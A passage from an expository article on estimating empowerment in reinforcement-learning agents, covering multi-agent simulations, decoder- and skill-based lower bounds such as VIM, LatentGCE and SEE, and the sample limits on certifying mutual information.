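Shah and colleagues extend the method to groups in which each agent treats the others' actions as noise. The agents take turns adjusting how they divide their power until none can gain by changing alone. In a simulation of two pendulums joined by a tendon, one agent dominated when the agents' strengths were unequal, and the two cooperated when their strengths were similar. In a flock of 125, agents that maximized their own empowerment formed two bands moving in opposite directions.

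Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner had obtained a different result in 2019, when each of their agents searched a tree to count the different views it could reach. Their flocks stayed together and moved in the same direction. Shah and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the choice of sensor, which seems to have mattered at least as much in these experiments as the precision of the estimate.

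### Decoders and learned skills

Neural networks can estimate empowerment in worlds too large for any of these calculations. One method trains a *decoder*, a network that tries to guess from the sensor reading which actions the agent took. If q(a | s) is the probability that the decoder gives to action sequence a after reading s, then

$$I(A;S)\;\ge\;H(A)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 q(A\mid S)\bigr].$$

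H(A) is the uncertainty about the actions before anyone sees the reading, and the last term subtracts the decoder's average loss. A poor decoder lowers the bound but never invalidates it. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende used this kind of bound in a 2015 method called VIM. A later method, LatentGCE, learns a simplified model of the world's dynamics and uses it to estimate capacity. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, explain that LatentGCE needs data covering the action sequences available in highly empowered regions, and that this data becomes harder to provide in larger worlds.

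Ji and colleagues estimate closed-loop empowerment from skills instead. A skill is a behavior that can react to what happens, such as kicking a ball to the left. Their method, SEE, trains a collection of skills and a classifier that predicts from the outcome which skill the agent used. If the skills lead to clearly different outcomes, the agent has a lot of influence in the state where it started. A second network learns to move the agent to such states. In theory the estimate is a lower bound on empowerment, because the information that one collection of skills conveys can't exceed the maximum over all collections.

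Ji and colleagues tested SEE in Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 17 actions and observations of 1,345 numbers. After a billion training steps without any reward from the game, the agent unlocked seven or eight of the 22 achievements in each run. The best result they cite for earlier exploration methods without rewards is about 5.5. The agent learned to gather materials, make tools and avoid enemies, and early in training it built a shelter. In a simulated arena, a four-legged robot walked to the centre, where it had the most room to move. When they counted only influence over a ball, the robot went to the ball and kicked it in different directions. With VIM or LatentGCE, the robot did neither reliably.

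These results are good evidence that the method produces useful behaviour, but weaker evidence that its estimates are accurate. In the continuous tasks, the version that follows the definition sometimes learned to detect tiny movements, which gave high estimates without meaningful control. Ji and colleagues therefore used a different classifier by default. It would estimate the same quantity if the skill were independent of the state from which the classifier measures its effect. In training, however, they take that state from the middle of a run, after the skill has influenced it. The proof of the lower bound doesn't cover the version with this classifier. The bound also assumes that the networks estimate average scores correctly.

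Even a valid lower bound can rank states wrongly. If an agent has 10 bits of empowerment in one room and 5 in another, but has learned skills worth 3 bits in the first and 4 in the second, it will prefer the second. Further training may correct the mistake, but if the agent rarely visits the first room, it may never learn what it could do there.

### What samples can certify

David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved in 2020 that if an estimator assumes nothing about the distributions involved, any lower bound on mutual information that it can guarantee with high confidence from N samples grows at most in proportion to log N.

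The reason resembles the birthday problem. Suppose an observer sees a million pairs of actions and readings, and no pair occurs twice. There may be 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely pairs, each with its own action and reading, which would make the mutual information 100 bits. But if there were only 2⁴⁵ such pairs, chosen at random from the larger set, there would still be a more than 98 per cent chance of no repetition in a million samples. The two cases would look the same, so the observer can't safely claim much more than 45 bits. Ruling out the smaller sets would take around 2⁵⁰ samples, or about 10¹⁵.

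Some training methods have a stricter limit. If a classifier must pick the true skill out of a batch of 1,024 candidates, the usual bound based on its success can't exceed log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, however different the skills' outcomes are. Ji and colleagues train their classifier with comparisons of this kind.

An agent that tests its own influence has an advantage over the observer, because it chooses the distribution of its actions and therefore knows H(A). Suppose it sets 100 switches by tossing coins, and in each of a million new trials a decoder gives probability 0.999 to the correct position of every switch. The decoder bound then certifies more than 98 bits with 95 per cent confidence. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since the estimator no longer has to allow for every possible distribution of actions. The estimator does need a decoder that works on settings it has never seen. If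 the display showed the switches in a cipher that the decoder couldn't break, the decoder could only guess and the bound would be about zero, although the agent would still have 100 bits of empowerment.
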